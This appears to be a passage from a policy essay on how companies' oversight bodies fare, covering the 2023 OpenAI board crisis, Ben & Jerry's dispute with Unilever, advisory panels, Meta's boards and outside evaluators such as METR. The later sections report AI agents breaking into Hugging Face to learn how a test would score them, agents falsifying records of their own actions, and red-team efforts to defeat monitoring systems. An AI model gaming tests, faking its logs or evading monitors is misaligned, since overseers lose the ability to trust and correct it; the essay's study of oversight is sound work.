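In 2026, witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* gave some of the background to the dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been worried about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document about Altman's conduct. Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Yet both Sutskever and Murati had signed the employees' letter. Republic World reports that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman. According to CTech, he told the court he had believed that OpenAI would not survive otherwise.

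The directors lost Sutskever, one of their four votes, and Murati, the executive they had put in charge, though neither had come to trust Altman. Both seem to have decided that keeping OpenAI together mattered more. Money may have influenced the staff too. Many employees owned stakes in the company and were waiting to sell part of them in a deal led by Thrive. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

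The directors also explained themselves badly. They had a 52-page document but told the public only that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which gave employees who might have taken their side very little to go on. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad," Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Altman had more allies inside the company who could keep him informed than the outside directors did. Before the crisis, those directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

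The shrinking board was an early sign of trouble that outsiders could see. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the others had not agreed on replacements. A board that can't fill its own seats is probably already divided, and this one was so small that one director's change of mind was enough to undo the majority.

Employees had no formal vote on the dismissal. Their threat to leave worked because Microsoft could hire them and already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so most of the business could have moved outside the nonprofit's control. Anyone checking an internal oversight body's rules for ways to override it should also ask who could make its decisions impossible to carry out.

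### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board at the ice cream maker, which was known for its progressive politics. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and the other nine directors chose one another and their successors. The contract gave the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and gave Unilever "primary responsibility" for finance and operations, along with the right to appoint the chief executive.

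This worked tolerably for about twenty years. The board says its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever to keep a factory open in Waterbury, Vermont. The two sides argued often, but in private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The board had insisted on this against Unilever's wishes. It saw this as a decision about the mission and the brand, though Unilever could as easily call it operational. The chief executive, who controlled the company's website, added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News the same day that the announcement did not reflect its position.

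In June 2022, Unilever gave Avi Zinger, Ben & Jerry's licensee in Israel, permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The brand's independent board sued, then settled that December. Under the settlement, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million for human rights groups and to buy from Palestinian almond growers. The two sides then disagreed over which groups should get the money, and the board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of, among other things, missing payments and blocking Ben & Jerry's statements on Gaza. Unilever denied censoring the company.

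In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company, Magnum. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. That disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members have left, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

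A federal judge dismissed most of the second lawsuit on August 21, 2026. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the independent directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf. But the judge wrote that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The board could veto some uses of the brand, but under this ruling it could not go to court in the company's name when the owner ignored it.

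Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The three have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice, so they may yet prove independent (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). But directors who have watched an owner rewrite the eligibility rules will know that the owner could do the same to them.

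Funding was another weak point. Unilever stopped funding the foundation in June 2025, after saying its trustees had resisted an audit. A year later the foundation warned that its operations were at risk, though Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing funds (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In September 2026 Magnum accused Mittal in court of appointing friends to the board and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the filing part of a campaign to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights. No court has ruled on those accusations. The dispute was still running in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

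From the start, the contract made the board responsible for the company's values but gave the owner control of the money, the staff and even the website where the company would announce them.

### Fried and Reiter's case for an override

Fried and Reiter use these two fights to warn that "guardians", their term for overseers who can put a mission ahead of profit and who choose their own successors, may do too much as well as too little. Nobody can dismiss guardians for bad judgment, and a company can't pay them by results when the goal is as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and employees want their shares to rise.

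The worst outcome, in their view, is "double trouble", when guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They say this happened both times investors could not remove the guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop ice cream sales in the West Bank, but the sales there ended up with a seller who no longer needed their permission. OpenAI's directors thought Altman could not be trusted with safety, but he stayed and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati later left to found competitors.

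Their remedy is an override like Anthropic's, which they call a kill switch. They are confident that it makes a similar blowup at Anthropic much less likely, reasoning that guardians who fear dismissal will avoid extreme steps. Fried predicted in an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that if investors really objected to a plan, "the guardians will back off".

Fried and Reiter warn that a failed attempt to protect a mission can leave it with fewer defenders than before. The danger is real and neglected, but their three cases support the warning much better than they support their remedy.

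A supermajority override protects guardians when many owners have to agree to use it. Unilever was the only stockholder of Ben & Jerry's, so such an override would have let it dismiss the board whenever it liked. The sellers had wanted an independent board because they didn't trust Unilever with the mission. The board failed partly because it was weak. It could object to a license, but it could not stop Unilever from transferring the rights and, under the 2026 ruling, could not sue on the company's behalf afterward. Stronger guardians might have gotten their way, whatever one thinks of the decision.

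The cost to investors is also unclear. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but it released disappointing results in the same week, and the news story that Fried and Reiter cite attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Unilever's chief executive later announced his retirement after a failed attempt to buy a much larger business from the drug company GSK. The boycott did damage Unilever, and at least half a dozen states decided to sell its securities, but it can't account for all of the company's problems in those years. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

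An investor override would probably not have changed much at OpenAI in 2023 once the directors had dismissed Altman. Investors would have used it over the weekend, and Altman would have returned a few days sooner. It could have helped only by discouraging the directors from dismissing him. Whether that would have been better for safety depends on whether the directors were right about Altman, which Fried and Reiter don't try to settle. They allow that the directors may have had other reasons for the dismissal.

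The effect of the 2023 crisis on OpenAI's mission is also hard to assess. By late 2025 the company had a Safety and Security Committee that could veto releases, and D'Angelo sat on it. Nobody can show that the crisis led to this, but it may be too early to conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

The only evidence that an override works is the absence of a public fight at Anthropic, and this evidence is weak. Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public fight, and it had no override. Anthropic's Trust was less than three years old when Fried and Reiter's paper came out, and they list other possible explanations, including the company's youth and the people involved.

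The paper also assumed that ordinary investors would control the override. It expected a public share sale to dilute the seven co-founders' holdings and make it harder for them to block the override. Instead, after the November sale, outside investors probably could not use it without the founders' support.

### Do overseers who must please investors guard anything?

One objection to Fried and Reiter is that overseers who must keep investors happy will stop resisting them. Fried and Reiter partly agree, writing that an override makes overseers more likely to do too little. But they argue that investors would not remove overseers when humanity was actually in danger, partly because investors would fear public anger or government intervention.

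That may be true if everyone can see the danger. It is less convincing for the decisions AI overseers are likely to face, such as whether to hold back a model because of a few odd test results. Investors could sincerely believe the overseers were unreasonable, and nobody would find out who was right until the model had been in use for months.

An override changes overseers' choices even before anyone uses it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that winning a dispute with management would do the mission 10 units of good, while losing would do 5 units of harm because overseers and sympathetic staff would leave. A dispute is then worth starting only if the chance of winning is above one in three.

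| | Chance of winning | Average result for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Without an override | 50% | +2.5 |
| With an override | 20% | −2 |

In this example, the threat of an override leads sensible overseers to keep quiet about something they would otherwise have fought. Fried and Reiter could point out that this avoids the harm of losing, but it also gives up a fight that was worth having. If the chance of winning had been only 20% to begin with, as it perhaps was at OpenAI, overseers would have done better to wait, whether or not investors could remove them.

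The lesson from both disputes is that overseers should work out how a confrontation would unfold before they start one. OpenAI's directors could have found a chief executive who would stay and prepared a written explanation for staff. Ben & Jerry's directors could have asked what Unilever would do with the Israeli business if they refused to renew the license.

Fried and Reiter are right that overseers nobody can remove are a danger, but that doesn't mean investors should have the power to remove them. A court or an attorney general could instead have the power to dismiss overseers for misconduct or neglect. This would hold overseers accountable without letting investors remove them for being cautious.

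Fried and Reiter also looked to older companies for reassurance. The Hershey Company and the drug company Novo Nordisk both answer to a trust or foundation whose trustees or directors are not ordinary investors, and neither has had a comparable crisis. But those controlling bodies need the company's profits to pay for a school or for medical research, so they want much the same thing as other stockholders. Patagonia's controlling trust has an environmental purpose, but the company has no outside investors to fight with. That leaves only three companies with a sharp built-in conflict between the controlling body's purpose and investors' interests. Three cases can show that a crisis is possible, but they are far too few to show how often one happens or which rule prevents it.

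### Advisers whom companies could drop

An advisory panel can disappear without a dispute. In 2016, DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business. The business's main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients with possible kidney damage. The reviewers could investigate, hire outside experts and publish their findings, which gave the public more than it gets from either Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Committee.

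In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the team's review panel ended. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers had done nothing to provoke the panel's closure, but they were attached to a unit that the parent company could reorganize.

The overseers had seen this weakness and, in their second annual report five months earlier, had urged DeepMind Health to make its separation from Alphabet, Google's parent company, more binding. DeepMind Health had not done so before the merger made the request moot. When overseers publicly ask their company to put its promises into legal form, outsiders should watch whether it does.

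Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019 and closed it on April 4, before it had held any of its four planned meetings. More than two thousand employees had signed a petition against one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another appointee had already declined the seat.

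The employees objected to who sat on the council. But the announcement had also given the members no decisions to make and no right to information, so Google lost little by closing it. Google only had to cancel some meetings, whereas a company that has promised to wait for a panel's approval has to replace the panel or break the promise.

Axon's ethics board lasted longer, and in 2019 the company accepted its advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In the spring of 2022 most of the board's members voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools, and most of the board resigned over it.

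The resignations were of some use. By the time the members announced they were leaving, Axon had paused the project after criticism from the board and many others. But overseers can resign only once, and the company can then replace them, as Axon did. The board's earlier success on facial recognition was also a poor guide to what would happen next, because Axon had good commercial reasons to accept that advice. Many people distrusted the technology, and it often misidentified darker-skinned faces. How a company responds to advice its chief executive dislikes is a better early sign.

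### The safety board that Microsoft skipped

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before release. Unlike the advisers at Google and Axon, it could withhold approval. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. That version used an early form of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

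The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then said that small tests had included results from an early version. It said the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand but had approved them later.

The episode also contributed to the distrust behind Altman's dismissal. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missed approval from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway. The directors had just finished a board meeting of about six hours in which nobody mentioned it.

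The people running the test bypassed the safety board by not asking for its approval, and the board had no way to notice. A release veto covers only the releases that the rules bring to the overseers, and small tests on real users are the easiest to leave out. OpenAI's present Committee may have the same problem with models that management does not consider "major".

One early sign appeared in public in November 2022, more than two months before Microsoft announced the new Bing, when a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was behaving badly. It isn't certain that this user was using the early GPT-4, but a safety board with even one employee assigned to read user complaints might have started asking questions.

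### Firm powers over a small subject

Meta's Oversight Board is better protected than any of the advisory panels above. To fund the board, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke, and later committed another $150 million. It also promised to obey the board's rulings on whether a particular post should stay up, unless that would break the law.

Meta must respond to the Oversight Board's wider recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The board's cases are mostly about what people post. It has little say over the ranking systems that decide how many people see a post, or over advertising, Meta's main source of revenue.

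In May 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board agreed that the company had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but ruled that it could not leave the suspension open-ended. Facebook then set it at two years. While considering the case, the board had sent Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven, including some about how Facebook's design and ranking had spread Trump's posts. Although the board's ruling led Facebook to change the suspension, the board could not make the company explain whether its product had made things worse.

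In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the Oversight Board said Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and outside its regular procedure. The changes affected far more posts than the board could ever review individually. This weakness had been visible since 2019 in the board's charter, which made its rulings on posts binding but its advice on policy optional.

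A company may find it easier to give up control over a narrow subject, and there is nothing wrong with starting there. But the Oversight Board's many binding rulings are not evidence that it restrains Meta's most important decisions.

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy order. In a settlement with the regulator, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to create a privacy committee of independent directors on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one takes a supermajority, so Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling stockholder, cannot do it alone. The privacy committee approves the company's privacy compliance officers, and only it can remove them. An outside assessor reports directly to the committee every quarter.

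This arrangement is better on appointment, information and independence than anything publicly known at Anthropic or OpenAI. It gives the overseers staff whom management can't dismiss and a source of information that doesn't go through the chief executive.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to comply fully with the order, misled parents about whom their children could talk to on the Messenger Kids app, and misrepresented how much private data some app developers could access. The agency said the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt and went to court to stop it.

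These were allegations, and much of the conduct involving the children's app came before the committee existed. The assessor's findings are more relevant because they concern the program the committee oversaw. They could count in the committee's favor, since the order intended the assessor to report serious gaps, but the committee evidently had not gotten those gaps closed quickly enough for the FTC.

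FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra predicted trouble in 2019 and voted against the settlement because it left Facebook's business model and financial incentives unchanged. The committee could control who ran the privacy program but could not delay a product launch, and the changes the FTC proposed in 2023 suggest that this was a weakness. The agency wanted to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied with the order, and from profiting from the data of users under 18.

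## Choosing between embedded bodies and outside third parties

According to the FTC, an outside assessor found the gaps in Facebook's privacy program that the board's privacy committee was supposed to make the company fix. Frontier AI companies also let outsiders examine their work. These outsiders can't stop a release, but they have published far more about safety at Anthropic and OpenAI than the trustees or the Committee have.

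### Six kinds of overseer on the five checks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews companies' safety claims under agreements that set out what it may see and publish. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work with public money. Auditors check a company's records or practices for a fee. Since October 2026, Anthropic has given a METR team desks in its offices. Anthropic calls them embedded evaluators, but they are outsiders with unusually good access, since they work for METR and have no place in Anthropic's legal structure.

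Two of the five checks need adapting for outsiders. The question of who appoints them becomes who invites them in and can send them away, and the question of who can dissolve them becomes who can edit or block what they publish.

| Overseer | Who chooses it or can end its work | Power over a release | What it sees | Who pays, and what ties remain | Who can overrule or silence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
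| The Trust | Sitting trustees | Indirect, by replacing directors | What it reasonably requests, with exceptions | Anthropic pays for trustees' time; they own no stock | Probably the founders and employees together |
| The Committee | The Foundation's board | Can halt it | Management's briefings; the chair also sees directors' papers | Most members are also directors of the company | The Foundation's board, by changing the members |
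| Contracted evaluator, such as METR | The company, by agreement | None | What the company agrees to share | Donors pay; the company may give free use of models; some staff have friends there | The company can redact, and under some agreements veto |
| Government tester | The government, but the company can decline | None, unless a law grants it | Models, sometimes before release | Taxpayers pay; the tester wants future access | Ministers, or the company by refusing access |
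| Paid auditor | Usually the company | None | What the contract covers | The company pays; the auditor wants repeat business | The client, unless the contract or a law requires publication |
| Evaluators placed inside Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | None | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Donors pay; daily contact with staff | Anthropic can redact set categories but not veto |

An embedded body can have a vote that binds management and a right to information that doesn't depend on management's goodwill. But it works under rules the company helped write, among people who mostly share the company's outlook, and it rarely tells the public anything. An outside evaluator can publish its findings and refuse bad terms, but it sees only what the terms it accepts allow, and the most it can do about a dangerous model is warn people.

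An evaluator also loses less by walking away than an overseer does. An ethics board that resigns has used its only means of pressure, while METR could leave one company and continue working with the others. An evaluator that works at several companies can make comparisons that no trustee can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

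Outsiders can do technical work that part-time overseers can't. METR's *Updates* page lists two attempts, each lasting three weeks, to defeat companies' internal systems for monitoring AI agents. One was at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI, where a Redwood Research employee helped. Both found new vulnerabilities. As far as is publicly known, neither the trustees nor the Committee has staff who could do this.

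Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents that a company missed. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

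### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument concerns misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models probably aren't hiding dangerous abilities, and that undetected severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder kinds of misalignment, but calls this only "somewhat likely" for the worst kind.

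Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter any conclusion.

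Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

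The internal version also included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured and would have had no way to know it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk is low won't hold for long, because the risk is low only while models are limited and will grow as they improve. An evaluator can point this out, but it can't set a deadline for Anthropic to produce better evidence or hold back the next model until it does. Anthropic's directors could do both, and the trustees can choose most of them.

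### More access, but less for the public to see

A second METR project at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much better access this time, but the public saw less of the material behind the project. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, though it could refuse individual requests.

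In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Test scores alone gave 1.9 in the main analysis, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the team relied on other evidence too. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative, so the public can't see it.

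Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, since speeding up competitors would probably make everyone less safe. But the redactions also protect the company's own secrets, and readers can't tell how far each motive explains a given redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

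METR could still report that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential version, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

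A company will be tempted to round such a number in its own favor. The trustees could have asked for the private version and objected to the public wording, but they have not said that they did.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks the arrangement requires too much of evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue over it and standards can't develop.

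She is right that a trusted verdict is a poor substitute for evidence, but some of this evidence probably has to stay secret. The trustees of an embedded body already handle confidential material, so they could read the redacted passages, with a technical adviser if necessary, and state publicly whether each redaction was justified. Readers would then have a second opinion on the redactions without the company revealing the passages to competitors.

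### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in outsiders soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 29, 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the agreed period as June 26 to July 13. Fortune had reported a start date of July 7, which is when nearly all the transcripts begin.

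The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They complained that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

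The investigators spent six days there and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They estimate that they ended up with a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. Under the original plan they would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts, and METR writes that the later visits led to significant revisions. OpenAI deserves credit for this, because it could have stopped after two days, but that also means the quality of the investigation depended on the company's goodwill.

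Some limits on the investigation had little to do with goodwill. The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers. The three investigators couldn't read a thousand transcripts of that length, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had joined the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and judging the attackers too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

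OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty to be published, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators were free from the start to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those disclosed in the report.

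The outside investigators admitted that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their findings, but anyone who reads a report by investigators the company invited should assume that the company's feelings had some effect on the wording.

The investigation was useful. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers. They also found that agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and had done so at least once in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments, but overseers who rely on such records need to know that a model can fake them.

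The largest gap is that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how competently the company had investigated, whether its planned fixes were good enough, or how the behavior had arisen in training. METR had set out its idea of a proper investigation a day before the agreement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more ambitious one, with searches through the training data for similar incidents. The outsiders therefore studied the models closely but hardly examined the management. Nobody independent has publicly explained why the warnings in May and June went no further.

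### Who pays and who can end the work

METR took no money from OpenAI for the investigation, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. That is far less than the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR had raised in the six months to August 2026, and METR can't use it to pay salaries. A company that wanted to punish METR would do more damage by withholding access, since METR would then have much less to write about.

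Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, it has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

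Staff also move between the two sides. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 to join METR, and explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His move is less worrying than one in the opposite direction, like Cuéllar's from the Trust to Anthropic's management, because evaluators who hope for a job at a company have a reason to go easy on it. But a former employee may still have friends at the company or own its stock, and Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess.

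METR's record doesn't suggest that Anthropic has captured it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February 2026 report, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic then gave METR more access, and another two critical reviews followed in the autumn. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic has compared its new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks, but unlike Anthropic, a bank can't remove its examiners.

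Government testers don't have to please a client, but they can still lose access. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the Financial Times. A year earlier, the company had described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development. Neither side has said that the relationship is over. The US center also developed around voluntary agreements with the companies. It has its own conflict of interest to manage, because its adviser Christiano also sits on OpenAI's Committee.

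Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep outsiders away. One outside partner built all four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests afterward and later resumed them with stricter requirements. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Giving more people access to an unreleased model also increases the risk that it will leak.

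Paid auditors have the most obvious conflict, since the client can hire someone else next year. Financial auditing has long had this problem. At companies listed in the United States, the board's audit committee hires and pays the auditor so that management can't dismiss one for being strict. AI auditors also lack the detailed standards that accountants have. They can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures much more easily than whether those procedures are good enough. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also helps clients adopt Claude, so its independence deserves more scrutiny than METR's finances do.

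### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Mowshowitz notes that this is the only part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development that Anthropic will carry out alone. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the METR team had started.

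EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. They have company laptops, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to terms quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the publishing arrangement is better than the one for the October review. Anthropic can't veto a report, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

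How much this improves on the November assessment depends on those categories. Most of what Anthropic removed then was information that might have helped competitors. If "how its models are built" is read broadly enough to include the same material, the public will see little more than before.

The trustees can't ask for a test result they have never heard of. The arrangement does address this problem, because six people who eat lunch with the staff will hear about some of those results. OpenAI's old board learned of Microsoft's unapproved Bing test in much the same way.

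People who share an office may also start to think alike. Ayres and Braithwaite worried about this, and bank regulators rotate their resident examiners partly to prevent it. METR could rotate its people too, though it may not have enough who are qualified.

### How an embedded body could commission a review

An embedded body with power but no technical staff could rely on an outside evaluator's staff, and could act on findings that the evaluator has no power to enforce. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have combined the two in this way so far. The Trust may request an outside review of Anthropic's risk report, but Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so as of August 2026. At OpenAI, the Committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face breach. The METR and Redwood investigators describe an agreement with OpenAI, and nothing public suggests that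 the Committee chose them or wrote their questions, though it may have had a say in private.

If the Committee had commissioned that investigation itself, it could also have asked how far up the company each early warning had gone, which was the most important question for its own job. The investigators would have sent it their full private report, with all hundred-odd quotations, before management had a chance to comment. Management could then have asked for redactions in the public version, and the Committee would have settled any dispute. If the findings were bad, the Committee could have refused to approve the next model until OpenAI fixed the problems.

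The Committee has most of what it would need for this. It can delay a release, and the Foundation can afford any evaluator and has a right to the company's models and staff time. The company's lawyers might argue that this right doesn't allow outside evaluators to read its incident logs. The Committee's best response would be to say that it won't approve a release without the report.

Anthropic's trustees would find it harder, because the company can refuse requests that cost too much and the trustees have no power to withhold approval. Their easiest route is probably through the board's safety and risk committee, which could ask METR to report to it as well as to the public. This would cost Anthropic very little, since the METR team is already in the building.

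Some conflicts of interest would remain even if an embedded body commissioned the evaluators. They would still need management's cooperation on the next job, so a contract of several years that only the overseers could end would protect them better. A Committee that writes the evaluators' questions is also unlikely to ask whether it was itself at fault. That question is open in the Hugging Face case, and someone other than OpenAI would have to ask it.

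## Drafting the rules of an oversight body

Several weaknesses of the Trust and the Committee come from a few words in a document. For example, OpenAI does not define "major" releases. Someone drafting rules for a new body can avoid many of these problems and can borrow from about fifty years of proposals.

### Designs to borrow from

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone argued that fines do little to change large companies, because the managers responsible rarely feel them and bad news gets filtered out before it reaches the top. He wanted a new federal commission to put public directors on the boards of the largest US companies, 262 of them at the time. Hirschtick (1976), in *The Conscience of a Corporation*, a review of the book, explains that these directors would work half-time, with a staff, and have nine main jobs, including checking that the company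 obeyed the law and running a hotline for whistleblowers.

Hirschtick's only complaint about the directors Stone proposed is that Stone asked too much of them. Stone replied that they would be worth having even as a "nagging reminder" of a company's obligations. That argument is weak for an AI company, because a symbolic overseer might reassure people who ought to be worried. Stone's better answer was that courts or agencies would appoint special public directors to work on a single problem, either at a company that kept breaking the law or in a troubled industry such as asbestos. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have had a special director whose only job was to make sure warnings reached the company's leaders.

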